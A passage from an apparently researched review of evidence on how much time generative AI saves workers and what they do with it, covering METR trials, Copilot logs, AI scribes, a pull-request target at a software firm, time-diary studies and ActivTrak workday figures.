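The slowdown is weak evidence about AI today, because these programmers knew their projects unusually well, the projects had strict standards, and much better tools have since replaced the ones they used. The gap between the time they thought they saved and the time measured matters more for surveys. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalyzed the data with a more cautious method suited to so few people and got a range from roughly no change to 42% longer. The 20% the programmers thought they saved is well outside that range, so the gap remains. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so Lijo could show only that AI helped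 on between 3% and 82% of the tasks.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found the same bias in a larger set of experiments, in which 2,691 people did short everyday tasks such as arithmetic and answering simple questions. In one experiment, people expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. On the easiest tasks, AI made them about 10 seconds slower. People predicted quite accurately how long they would take by themselves, but they took about twice as long as they expected with AI, largely because writing the prompt took so long.

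This result gives some support to Bick and colleagues' survey. They started from the hours respondents actually worked, which already include prompting, and asked them to estimate only how long the work would have taken without AI. People in the experiment judged that time well. But users who instead add up what they think AI saved on each task will probably overestimate the total.

### What METR has found since

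METR's second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new recruits 4% less, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR (2026) believes the true savings are larger but considers the trial only very weak evidence of their size.

The trial ran into difficulty because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed did not submit tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time. Some programmers also worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so they could not say how long each task had taken.

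In a February 2026 note, METR (2026) then tried to estimate savings from records of seven staff members' work with a coding agent in January. It used a language model to judge how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work. The staff appeared to work between 1.5 and 13 times as fast, which METR treats as a soft upper limit on their overall gain. For example, someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings does 20 hours' work in eight, so she is 2.5 times as fast over the day.

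Some of the work done with AI would not have been done without it, so doing it quickly freed no time. In a small sample from one staff member, such jobs made up about 47% of the time the sampled work was estimated to take without AI.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 about how AI affected both the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value. METR also examined public work by two people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value and concluded that both had overstated it. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may overrepresent AI enthusiasts.

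METR's latest study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined internal data from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to measure the pace of the whole company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Depending on the method, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The result suggests that AI now speeds up some expert work a great deal, but it does not measure hours saved, and few workplaces resemble an AI company.

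### Timing a task or comparing two ways of working

Timing a task accurately can still give a misleading estimate of the time a tool saves. Lijo's title refers to the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors at once, then lost two minutes bandaging his throat. Lijo contrasts the stopwatch view, which times a task with and without the tool, with a ledger view. The ledger view follows both ways of working until someone uses the result, and counts the errors that each lets through.

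Suppose two analysts use the same AI to write a one-page brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other sends the draft unchecked after six minutes. If we count only each analyst's own time, the first saved 56 minutes and the second saved 84. But if a colleague later spends an hour finding and fixing the two figures, the unchecked brief has taken 66 minutes in total, almost twice as long as the checked one. The second analyst could still honestly report the larger saving in a recall survey.

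Lijo judges whether a tool is worthwhile by dividing the time it saves per task by the extra errors it lets through per task. A tool that saves 18 minutes and lets through three more errors per hundred tasks breaks even when an error takes 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes, or ten hours, to deal with. If an error takes one hour, the tool still saves about 16 minutes per task. If it takes 15 hours, the tool loses 9 minutes per task, even though every user finishes sooner.

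Lijo applies this to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with management consultants. On a task the researchers chose because the AI handled it badly, consultants with GPT-4 and a short guide to prompting took 26.2 minutes instead of 37.7, but only 60.0% got the right answer, compared with 84.5% without AI. AI saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix, which is longer than the task took without AI. On tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI were 25% faster and did better work. How much time AI saves therefore depends on whether people can tell which tasks suit it.

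Checking also limits how much time even a perfect model can save. OpenAI's GDPval test compares AI with professionals on tasks that take an expert 404 minutes on average. Reviewing a draft takes 109 minutes, and GPT-5 needs about 4.5 minutes to write one. If an expert reviews every draft, the work can go at most 3.6 times as fast, even if no draft needs fixing. OpenAI announced that models were about 100 times as fast as experts, but that figure counted only the model's time.

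### Costs that fall on someone else

Generative AI can also create work for people who didn't use it. "Workslop" is a recent term for AI output that looks finished but leaves someone else to do the real work. According to the technology newsletter Platformer, CNBC found that about 40% of workslop comes from colleagues at the same level and at least 16% from people higher up.

Software teams have the most data on this. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes figures for 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that tracks engineering work. Individual developers kept their gains, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than those gains. In METR's first trial, programmers spent an average of 14.9 minutes per task on fixes after review when they could use AI and 9.7 minutes when they could not,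 though this difference could be due to chance.

Bick and colleagues' series leaves out the time that non-users lose to fixing other people's AI output. It counts every non-user as saving zero, even one who loses an afternoon to repairing a colleague's AI-written report. If each of the 61% of workers who do not use AI lost 15 minutes a week this way, the average saving would fall from 52 minutes to about 43.

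## Do workers turn the time AI saves into more output?

Workers turn some of the time AI saves them into more output, but probably well under all of it. Programmers write far more code with AI but release only somewhat more software. Doctors who use AI to write up their appointments see slightly more patients, and by a rough calculation the extra appointments take up about half of the time saved. Surveys of workers about their saved time seem to contradict each other.

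### What Danish and Korean workers reported

Danish workers say they mostly put the time AI saves them back into their jobs. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with Denmark's statistics office to survey 25,000 people in late 2024. The survey covered 11 occupations with high AI exposure, meaning that AI could help with or do many of their tasks, including accountants, teachers, software developers and office clerks. Among chatbot users, 85% moved saved time to other tasks, about 30% spent more time on the task that AI had sped up, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. The figures add up to more than 100% because some people used the time in more than one way.

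Suh and Oh's Korean survey led them to nearly the opposite conclusion, that workers had kept the gain from AI mainly as on-the-job leisure. They compared the time each AI user had saved with her output, which she rated against a level of 100 before AI. The correlation was 0.008, in effect zero, so people who had saved a lot of time did not report more extra output than people who had saved little.

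The Danish survey question counted how many workers put saved time to each use, without measuring how many minutes they spent on it. A clerk who saves an hour, then spends ten minutes clearing her inbox and fifty chatting, has moved time to another task. She has also taken a break, but she may be reluctant to admit that in a survey sent to her government mailbox.

### Does the Korean survey show on-the-job leisure?

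We can't infer from a correlation of zero between time saved and extra output what share of the saved time workers reinvested. Suppose AI makes three clerks 25% faster at a task that took each of them ten hours a week. Ana keeps working ten hours and raises her output from 100 to 125. Ben stops after eight hours, and his output stays at 100. Carla works nine hours and reaches 112.5. If they report time saved as the drop in hours they spend on the task, Ana has the most extra output but has saved no time, and the correlation is −1. Real workers also differ in how much AI helps them, which pushes the correlation up, since someone who gets a lot of help can both save more time and produce more. The two effects can cancel out and leave a correlation of zero.

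The result is more informative if respondents thought Suh and Oh were asking how much faster they could do the same work. In that case, workers who reinvested all the time they saved would produce about 1% more for each 1% of time saved. Suh and Oh estimate 0.00%, with a margin of error that reaches about 0.3%. This is evidence against full reinvestment, but it is weakened by the possibility that people misremembered how much time they saved, which would also pull the estimate toward zero. When Suh and Oh repeated the comparison task by task, the margin of error was wide enough to include full reinvestment.

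More than a third of users (36.1%) said their output had fallen since they started using AI. About 40% of this group said this was because they weren't used to the tool yet. Others may have taken "your individual output" to mean only the part they did themselves, without the AI. If so, reported output would fall most among the users AI helped most.

The increase in on-the-job leisure that Suh and Oh measured is also too small to support their conclusion. It was about 30 minutes in a 40-hour week, a third of the 90 minutes (3.8% of the week) that AI users saved. The other hour must have gone to other work or to a shorter day. So the two surveys may not disagree much, since many workers could have spent most of the saved time on other tasks and some of it on longer breaks.

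### What Danish workers did with the time

Workers who spend the saved time on other tasks do not always produce more. In Danish workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, only 12% of users said AI had brought them extra work. About 5% were doing more of the same tasks and 8% had taken on new ones. Where employers promoted chatbots, about 18% had taken on new tasks. Most people who moved time to other tasks must therefore have spent it on tasks they already had. They may have cleared a backlog or worked more carefully, but they may also have let those tasks take longer.

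Some of the new tasks exist only because of AI. Humlum and Vestergaard sorted workers' descriptions of the new tasks and found that 35% involved checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and another 26% involved fitting AI into the workplace. Many teachers mentioned detecting homework that pupils had written with AI, and 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot had extra work because of AI. This work takes up teachers' time without giving pupils any more teaching.

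Humlum and Vestergaard could not measure output directly because their data on company revenue stopped in 2022, so they used official pay records instead. By December 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out, chatbot users' earnings and recorded hours had changed no differently from those of similar workers who did not use chatbots. This was true even of daily users. The estimates rule out an average effect on earnings of more than 2%.

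That limit is too loose to show that workers produced nothing extra. If a Danish worker saved 3.8% of her time, as the Koreans did, put all of it into more output and got half of the gain in her pay, she would earn 1.9% more. Employers may also have kept the whole gain. A few users changed occupation, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but people who change occupation may differ from those who stay in ways unrelated to AI.

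### What office workers did with less email

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used software logs to follow 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms. Half of them, chosen at random, got Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Outlook, Word and Teams. Microsoft sells Copilot, and its researchers led the study. In the latest version of the paper, from November 2025, the 80% of this group who used Copilot spent two fewer hours a week on email. The quantity and mix of their tasks did not detectably change.

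The May 2025 version gives more detail. The table shows the changes for regular users, who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks.

| Per week | Average before the trial | Change for regular users |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on email | 11.7 | −3.6 |
| Hours on email outside normal working hours | 2.2 | −0.8 |
| Hours in Teams meetings | 5.2 | +0.2 |
| Hours in Word | 1.6 | +0.2 |
| Email conversations replied to | 13.6 | −0.2 |
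| Documents completed | 0.76 | +0.07 |

Only the changes in email hours are statistically significant. Regular users spent less time on email but answered about as many as before. Some of the time they saved, about 50 minutes a week, came from evenings and other hours outside the workday, so they may have gained free time without easing off at work.

That leaves nearly three hours of the working week, and the logs do not record what workers did with most of it. Dillon and colleagues found that regular users gained about four hours a week of "concentration time". They define this as blocks of at least 30 minutes in the workday with no activity in Outlook, so it includes long lunches as well as focused work.

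The trial also cannot rule out a sizable rise in output, because the margin of error for completed documents runs from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 21%. The workers may have produced more in forms that Dillon and colleagues did not track, such as spreadsheets or phone calls with clients.

*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper on more than 6,000 of these workers, found differences between firms that the average for meetings hides. Meeting time fell significantly at some firms and rose significantly at just as many others. Dillon and colleagues think that people changed their email habits first because they could do so without asking anyone. To hold shorter meetings or take on more reports, a worker needs her colleagues' agreement, and typically only about one in eight of those colleagues had Copilot.

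### A company that told its developers to double their output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company emailed its engineers a target of doubling their productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity by pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer submits for review before they go into the main version of a program. Its developers had unlimited access to commercial AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records to follow 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

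The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Little changed when the email went out. A developer's output rose by about 12% when she started using AI and kept growing as she used it more.

AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared AI users with coworkers in the same month and found a smaller gain, of about 46%. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 and reached everyone at once. Better AI models could explain this, but so could anything else that changed across the company. The most frequent AI users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. This doesn't show that heavier use would triple anyone's output, because people with a lot to build may also use AI more.

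Longer hours explain little of the gain. Developers were active on 15.2 days a month instead of 14.1, which He and colleagues estimate accounts for at most a fifth of the increase. Pull requests per active day rose from about 1.5 to about 2.9. He and colleagues did not measure how much time AI saved, so we cannot calculate what share of it developers put back into work. But developers probably could not have produced so much more if they had taken most of the saved time as breaks.

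He and colleagues found no sign that developers gamed the public target, for example by splitting one change into three, although such targets encourage gaming. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and developers submitted more than twice as many new features. Bug fixes rose even faster, by a factor of 2.6, but the records do not show whether developers were finally dealing with old faults or repairing new ones that AI had introduced.

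Reviewing the extra code took other people's time. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load doubled. Much of the review moved to AI tools. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is reassuring, but that measure would miss slower damage, such as code that is harder to maintain.

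The company also had an unusual amount of new code. In projects begun since 2022, developers' output rose by about 44% after they started using AI. In older projects it rose by 12%, which could be due to chance. He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry. They had no data on what the extra code was worth to customers.

### Why more code doesn't mean as much more software

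Developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, also produced much more code with AI but only somewhat more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 of them in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. Developers may take up a new tool just as they start a big project, so the study compared each adopter with a developer who had been equally active a year earlier. The table gives developers' output after they adopted each of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work without supervision.

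| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 times |

The company in He and colleagues' study set its target for pull requests, which come fairly early in the process of releasing software. On GitHub, developers submitted 2.5 times as many pull requests but published only 1.3 times as many releases. If the company follows the same pattern, its doubled output would bring a much smaller rise in what its customers get. But a release can contain more than it used to, so counting releases may understate the gain.

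The increase of about 30% in releases comes only from the two earlier generations of AI tools. According to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from MIT's business school, Demirer and colleagues did not estimate the effect of the newest tools, unsupervised agents, on releases because these agents cannot release software themselves.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Someone has to review the code, test it and decide that it is ready, and more code is a poor substitute for that. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which is low. If code and human effort count equally, a single stage of such a model looks like this:

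Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here Y is the stage's output, X is the code that reaches it and H is the human effort put into it. All three start at 1. If AI multiplies X by 2.8 and people do no more reviewing or testing, Y rises by 24%. Even unlimited code would raise Y by only 26%. But with X at 2.8 and 20% more human effort, Y rises by 47%.

So the gain depends heavily on how developers use the hours they save. A programmer who writes code faster adds little if she uses the saved time to write still more code, but much more of her work reaches users if she spends it on testing and reviewing. The equal weights are only an illustration, and Demirer and colleagues' full model links several stages.

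Finished software also needs users, because an app that nobody pays for or uses adds little to GDP, however many hours went into it. Demirer and colleagues counted new applications in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, especially in the App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. A growing share of new apps found almost no users. Some of these may be poor, and others may need more time to find an audience.

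These marketplaces don't include software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses, which is what the company with the doubling target makes. The GitHub figures come from public projects. Neither source shows whether AI has made such business software better or cheaper.

### Doctors who let AI take notes

Medicine has a clearer measure of output, the number of patients a doctor sees. An AI scribe listens to an appointment and drafts the notes that the doctor would otherwise type into the patient's record. In *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (April 2026), Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic medical centers, 1,809 of whom got an AI scribe.

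For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, clinicians with an AI scribe spent 16 fewer minutes writing notes than they otherwise would have. They also saw 0.49 more patients a week, an increase of 1.7%, which brought in about $167 more a month per clinician.

We can estimate a reinvestment share from these two figures. 1.7% of eight hours of appointments is about 8 minutes, half of the 16 minutes saved. Given the margin of error on patient numbers, the share could be anywhere from about 20% to 85%. This assumes that the extra patients took an average amount of appointment time. If they also added evening paperwork, the share is higher.

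Some of the other half went to different work on the same computer system. Total time in patients' records fell by 13.4 minutes, less than the time saved on notes. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* quotes the researchers as suggesting that clinicians used some of the time to check notes, answer patients' messages and deal with test results. This may well benefit patients, but it does not raise the number of visits.

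Work outside scheduled hours fell by about 3 minutes per eight hours of appointments, a change that could be due to chance. The drop was statistically significant in some of Rotenstein and colleagues' alternative calculations and among women, for whom it was about 6 minutes. The scribes may therefore have given some clinicians a little more free time in the evening.

Clinic scheduling probably limits how much of the saved time becomes extra appointments. If an AI scribe saves a doctor a minute or two on each patient, she cannot see another patient until the clinic shortens its appointment slots or adds one at the end of the day. The gain was larger for clinicians who used the scribe for at least half of their visits. They saved about 27 minutes on notes and saw one more patient a week, though they may have been the people the tool suited best.

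At four of the five centers, clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, so those who got one may have differed from the rest. Randomized trials avoid this problem. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers at UCLA assigned 238 doctors from 14 specialties to one of two scribes or to neither. Rotenstein and colleagues report that one product cut the time spent on notes by 9.5% and the other had no clear effect. The trial was short and took place at a single center, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. Rotenstein and colleagues also describe another randomized trial in which the scribe reduced total time in patients' records but did not reduce work outside normal hours once the researchers excluded extreme cases.

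Doctors tend to report saving more time than computer logs show. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a pilot at one medical group, where the logs showed a saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. Most of the doctors said they were saving hours a week outside clinic time alone. The comparison isn't exact, because the survey covered everyone and the logs covered only frequent users. But frequent users should have saved more than the rest, so the true gap is probably larger. The Danish and Korean surveys also rely on workers' own estimates.

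Clinicians also feel better with a scribe, whether or not they see more patients. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* covered 263 clinicians at six health systems. After 30 days with a scribe, the share with burnout had fallen from 51.9% to 38.8%, and clinicians spent less time on notes after hours. Thirty days is a short time, and they may simply have been pleased to get a tool they wanted. But a randomized trial supports the finding. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that clinicians with a scribe spent 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) less a day on notes and were less exhausted by their work.

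## Does AI shorten or lengthen the working day?

Nobody has yet shown convincingly that AI makes the working day much longer or much shorter. American time diaries suggest that in the year after ChatGPT appeared, people in jobs suited to it worked almost four hours more a week relative to other people. A widely reported analysis of office computers found that AI users had workdays up to 90 minutes longer than those of non-users. Both figures probably overstate AI's effect.

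### Diaries before and after ChatGPT

Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, used one-day diaries that 124,385 Americans kept between 2004 and 2023. They left out the technology sector to study people who use AI rather than people who build it.

The diaries don't record whether anyone used AI, so Jiang and colleagues scored occupations by their exposure to it. They started with the 1% of American AI patents that later patents cited most, about 9,000 in all. They gave OpenAI's GPT model each patent's title and abstract and the US Department of Labor's list of tasks for each of about 950 occupations, and had it rate the match from 1 to 10. An occupation's exposure in a given year is the sum of its ratings for patents from the latest five years. They then ranked occupations from 1 to 100. In 2023, information-systems managers and management analysts were near the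 top, and dancers, barbers and meat packers were near the bottom.

They also used the model to classify whether each patent would help people in an occupation or replace them. It labeled 77% of the patent-occupation pairings as help and 19% as replacement.

To study ChatGPT, which came out at the end of November 2022, Jiang and colleagues used a different score, developed by Eisfeldt and colleagues. It relies on a language model's judgments of which tasks people could do more effectively with ChatGPT. Jiang and colleagues used 8,148 diaries from 2022 and 2023 to compare how working time changed in more and less exposed occupations. They adjusted for age, schooling and family, and for changes that affected a whole state or industry.

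In 2023, each percentile step up the exposure ranking went with 0.075 more hours of work a week. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile therefore went with 3.75 more hours of work, or about 11% of average working time, and 3.85 fewer hours of leisure. The estimate measures the change in exposed workers' hours relative to less exposed workers', so exposed workers didn't necessarily add 3.75 hours to their own week. The estimate would be the same if their week grew by two hours while the less exposed group's shrank by an hour and three quarters.

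Jiang and colleagues' other comparisons gave smaller effects.

| Comparison | Extra work per week, 25th to 75th percentile |
|---|---|
| Exposure to ChatGPT, 2023 against 2022 | 3.75 hours |
| Exposure to AI patents, 2004–2023 | 2.25 hours |
| The same, allowing for lasting differences between occupations | 1.15 hours |
| Exposure to patents that help workers, minus those that replace them | 2.8 hours |
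| Exposure to AI monitoring, after 2020 against before | 2.2 hours |

Allowing for differences between occupations that predate AI roughly halves the effect, from 2.25 to 1.15 hours. Management analysts, for example, probably already worked longer than barbers. The leisure lost over the twenty years came out of relaxing, socializing and travel, while screen time hardly changed.

### Why a useful tool might lengthen the day

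Jiang and colleagues explain their results with a standard model of employment, in which the employer can't see exactly how hard someone works. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a share β of whatever the worker produces, and the worker chooses her effort, which Jiang and colleagues equate with hours. In its textbook form,

β = m² ÷ (m² + rcσ²) and e = βm ÷ c

where e is effort, m is what a unit of effort produces, c is how quickly effort becomes unpleasant, r is how much the worker dislikes risk, and σ² is how much her output depends on luck.

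Suppose m, c and rσ² all equal 1. The worker keeps half of any extra output, and her effort is 0.5. If AI raises m by 10%, her effort rises by about 20%, because she produces more per hour and the employer offers her a larger share. If AI doesn't change m but halves σ² by letting the employer measure her work more accurately, her effort rises by a third.

This version of the model rules out the income effect, so higher pay never leads people to work less. Jiang and colleagues add the effect back by letting workers who capture more of the gain from AI take some of it as leisure. Workers capture less when they have little leverage because there are few other employers to choose from, or when their firm has many rivals and has to pass its gains on to customers.

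Each part of this explanation has some support in the data. Working time rose more, and hourly pay was higher, where AI helped people than where it replaced them. To test the effect of monitoring, Jiang and colleagues ranked 65 occupations that people could do from home according to how far AI could track the work. After 2020, employees in the easily tracked occupations worked longer, while self-employed people, who have no boss to watch them, did not. As for competition, the increase in working time was 2.9 hours smaller where employers had the most trouble keeping staff.

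The monitoring test is the most ingenious, but it concerns the surveillance software that spread during the pandemic, not chatbots, so it isn't evidence of what happened when workers got a tool of their own. The effects on job satisfaction are also tiny. Employees in more exposed occupations rated their employers about 0.03 points lower on Glassdoor's five-point scale.

### Is 3.75 hours believable?

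The ChatGPT comparison uses one year before and one year after the release, so it can't show whether hours in exposed occupations were already rising. The margin of error is also wide, at roughly one to six and a half hours. Jiang and colleagues report the effect only in occupations that initially worked less than 45 hours a week, and conclude that AI pushes people with manageable schedules closer to their limits. But they had only 925 diaries from the long-hours occupations, and the estimate for that group could be off by 17 hours in either direction, so it doesn't show that those workers were unaffected.

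The size of the effect is harder to accept. Even in the third quarter of 2024, only 28% of employed Americans had used generative AI for work in the past week. If people in highly exposed occupations were 30 percentage points more likely to use it in 2023 than people in less exposed ones, and only users changed their hours, each user would have had to work 12.5 more hours a week to produce the estimated 3.75-hour effect. By the second quarter of 2026, Americans were using AI during about 2.5 hours of a 40-hour week, still less than the increase attributed to it three years earlier.

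AI could lengthen the day for people who don't use it, if managers raise their expectations of everyone. The estimated effect was 5.9 hours in states where people searched most for ChatGPT and 3.9 hours elsewhere. The difference would be consistent with an effect of AI, but it is well within the margin of error.

Changes in office work after the pandemic are another possible cause. Jobs suited to ChatGPT are mostly desk jobs, many of which can be done from home. Pabilonia and Vernon found that remote employees were working longer hours than before the pandemic, which would produce a similar pattern even without AI. Jiang and colleagues' adjustments for industry and state would not remove a change that affected desk workers across all industries.

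Computer records from the same period suggest the opposite. ActivTrak's *Employees End Their Workday 37 Minutes Earlier Than One Year Ago* (2023) reports that the workday came to end 37 minutes earlier over the year to the second quarter of 2023, or about three hours earlier over a five-day week. ActivTrak sells software that employers use to monitor staff, so the people it tracks mostly have desk jobs that suit ChatGPT. Fortune (2023) reported that these employees got as much done as before. Some of the lost time may have been idle, because ActivTrak measured the span from the start of the workday to the end. But a large rise in desk workers' hours during those months should have shown up in these records.

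The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since collected diaries for 2024 and 2025, so economists could repeat Jiang and colleagues' comparison with three years of data after ChatGPT instead of one, which would be a better test. The Danish pay records, which show no change in hours, have the advantage of covering people who said they used chatbots, though they may miss unpaid overtime.

### A company where AI filled the gaps in the day

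AI can also make a workday fuller without making it longer. In a 2026 Harvard Business Review article, Aruna Ranganathan and Xinqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, described this happening at an American technology company with about 200 employees. According to ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, they spent eight months observing and interviewing staff who had chosen to start using generative AI.

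People took on work that had belonged to others, with product managers writing code and researchers doing engineering tasks. Engineers then spent extra time teaching their colleagues to program with AI. Workers also sent prompts during what used to be breaks and kept several jobs going at once. Each small addition hardly felt like work, but together they left fewer pauses in the day, and many people felt stretched once the novelty wore off.

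This is the opposite of the on-the-job leisure that Suh and Oh found among Korean AI users. Both findings could be true, since a small technology company whose workers chose to use AI differs from a national workforce. Ranganathan and Ye saw things that surveys and pay records miss, such as a prompt sent over lunch. But they studied one company without a comparison group, so they couldn't show how many hours AI had added, or whether the company's growth would have stretched its staff anyway.

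Surveys suggest that some of the pressure comes from employers. *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an October 2026 poll of 1,068 full-time American computer-based workers. In the poll, 46% of AI users said they had faced higher expectations since they started using AI, while only 26% had put saved time into additional tasks. Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, paid for the poll.

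### Where the 90 minutes came from

In early November 2026, news sites reported that AI users work up to 90 minutes longer a day. Wilkins (2026), in *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day*, presented the figure as extra work by white-collar staff. The figure comes from an October 29 press release by ActivTrak, *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026). ActivTrak has a commercial interest in the subject because its customers are employers who want to know how AI affects their staff.

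Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) reports that ActivTrak analyzed 9,140 office workers at 467 companies between April and September 2026. The average workday was 7.6 hours for non-users and 8.4 to 9.1 hours for AI users, so the 90-minute figure compares non-users with the top of the AI users' range. These are again spans, not hours of active work, so someone who takes a long lunch and answers messages after dinner can have a long span without doing extra work.

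The three groups of AI users were light (under 10 minutes of AI a day), regular (10 to 45 minutes) and heavy (more than 45 minutes, in at least five sessions). If the range of 8.4 to 9.1 hours covers all three groups, as Tech Times UK's account suggests, then even light users had workdays at least 48 minutes longer than non-users'. Using AI for under 10 minutes a day is unlikely to have added that much time.

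The heaviest users may not have had the longest days. They did 18 more minutes of after-hours work than non-users, and after-hours work made up 32.3% of their workday, compared with 31.9% for non-users. If those percentages refer to the whole span, heavy users' days averaged about 8.4 hours, at the bottom of the range, and the 90-minute gap would apply to people who used AI less.

### Do busy people simply use more AI?

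Tech Times UK points out that people who already work long days may be more likely to take up AI because they have more emails to answer and more documents to read. Part-time staff and people whose work is mostly away from the computer would have short recorded days and little use for a chatbot.

ActivTrak's other publications support this explanation. ActivTrak (2025) found a much smaller gap between AI users and non-users. *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (ActivTrak, 2026) followed the average workday of 163,638 employees over three years. *Moving Beyond the Hype* (Altemus, 2026) compared moderate AI users with the small group who had built AI most deeply into their work.

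| Published | What ActivTrak compared | Length of the workday |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | All employees, in the year to mid-2023 | Fell from 10h 37m to 10h |
| March 2025 | AI users and non-users | 8 minutes longer for users |
| March 2026 | All employees, 2023 to 2025 | Fell from 8h 53m to 8h 44m |
| Mid-2026 | Moderate and deepest AI users | 7h 5m and 6h 46m |
| October 2026 | Non-users and AI users | 7.6 hours and 8.4 to 9.1 hours |

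ActivTrak's two averages for 2023 differ by about an hour, so its samples or definitions must have changed between publications. This gap is larger than most of the effects in the table.

The figures for March 2026 are the most useful because they show what happened as AI spread. The share of employees using AI rose from about 53% to 80% in two years. If adopting AI added even 48 minutes to a person's day, this rise should have lengthened the average workday by about 13 minutes, but the average fell by nine minutes. Other changes may have hidden an effect, though probably not a large one. Weekend work did increase by more than 40%.

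In the same publication, ActivTrak compared 10,584 people's activity in the 180 days before and after they adopted AI. Time spent in every kind of application rose by at least 27%, and time spent on email more than doubled. This looks like stronger evidence for longer days, but such an increase would add well over an hour and a half to a typical day of six and a half productive hours, and average productive time rose by only 19 minutes between 2023 and 2025. Many of the 10,584 may have been new hires or people who had moved into busier jobs, and so started using AI at the same time as their work increased.

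Altemus found that AI users were productive for 17 minutes a day longer than non-users, and that this gap stayed the same for three quarters. She takes this as proof of a lasting gain from AI, but it could equally be a lasting difference between the people who use AI and those who don't, since a gain from the tools should have grown as the tools improved. Her conclusion that deep use of AI leads to shorter days has the same weakness as the 90-minute headline. Only 2,369 people, 2% of the workforce she studied, were in the group that used AI most deeply, and they may already have had shorter days before they used AI.

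To separate the effect of AI from the habits of its users, researchers have to assign the tool at random. In the Copilot trial, which did this, regular users spent less time on email outside working hours. Developers at the company with the doubling target became active on slightly more days, but their tools were not assigned at random, so AI may not have caused the increase.

Accounts also differ by rank. *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* (Cawley, 2026) reports that most ordinary workers disagree with their bosses about whether AI has shortened the working day. The Zoom research that Royle describes put the time workers won back at 30 minutes a day, but they took it in the middle of the workday, which doesn't shorten the day's span.

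## What do people do with the time AI saves them at home?

American households that started using ChatGPT spent a larger share of their time online on leisure, according to browsing records from their home computers. How much time ChatGPT saved them is much less certain, because the records measure how long people spent on websites but not what they got done there. AI at home also replaces some services people used to pay for, which can lower GDP while leaving them better off.

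### Browsing before and after ChatGPT

Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, used 2021–2024 data on more than 200,000 households from Comscore, a company that measures web traffic. The households let Comscore track a home computer in return for rewards such as free software. By the end of 2024, 16.3% of households had used ChatGPT on that computer at least once.

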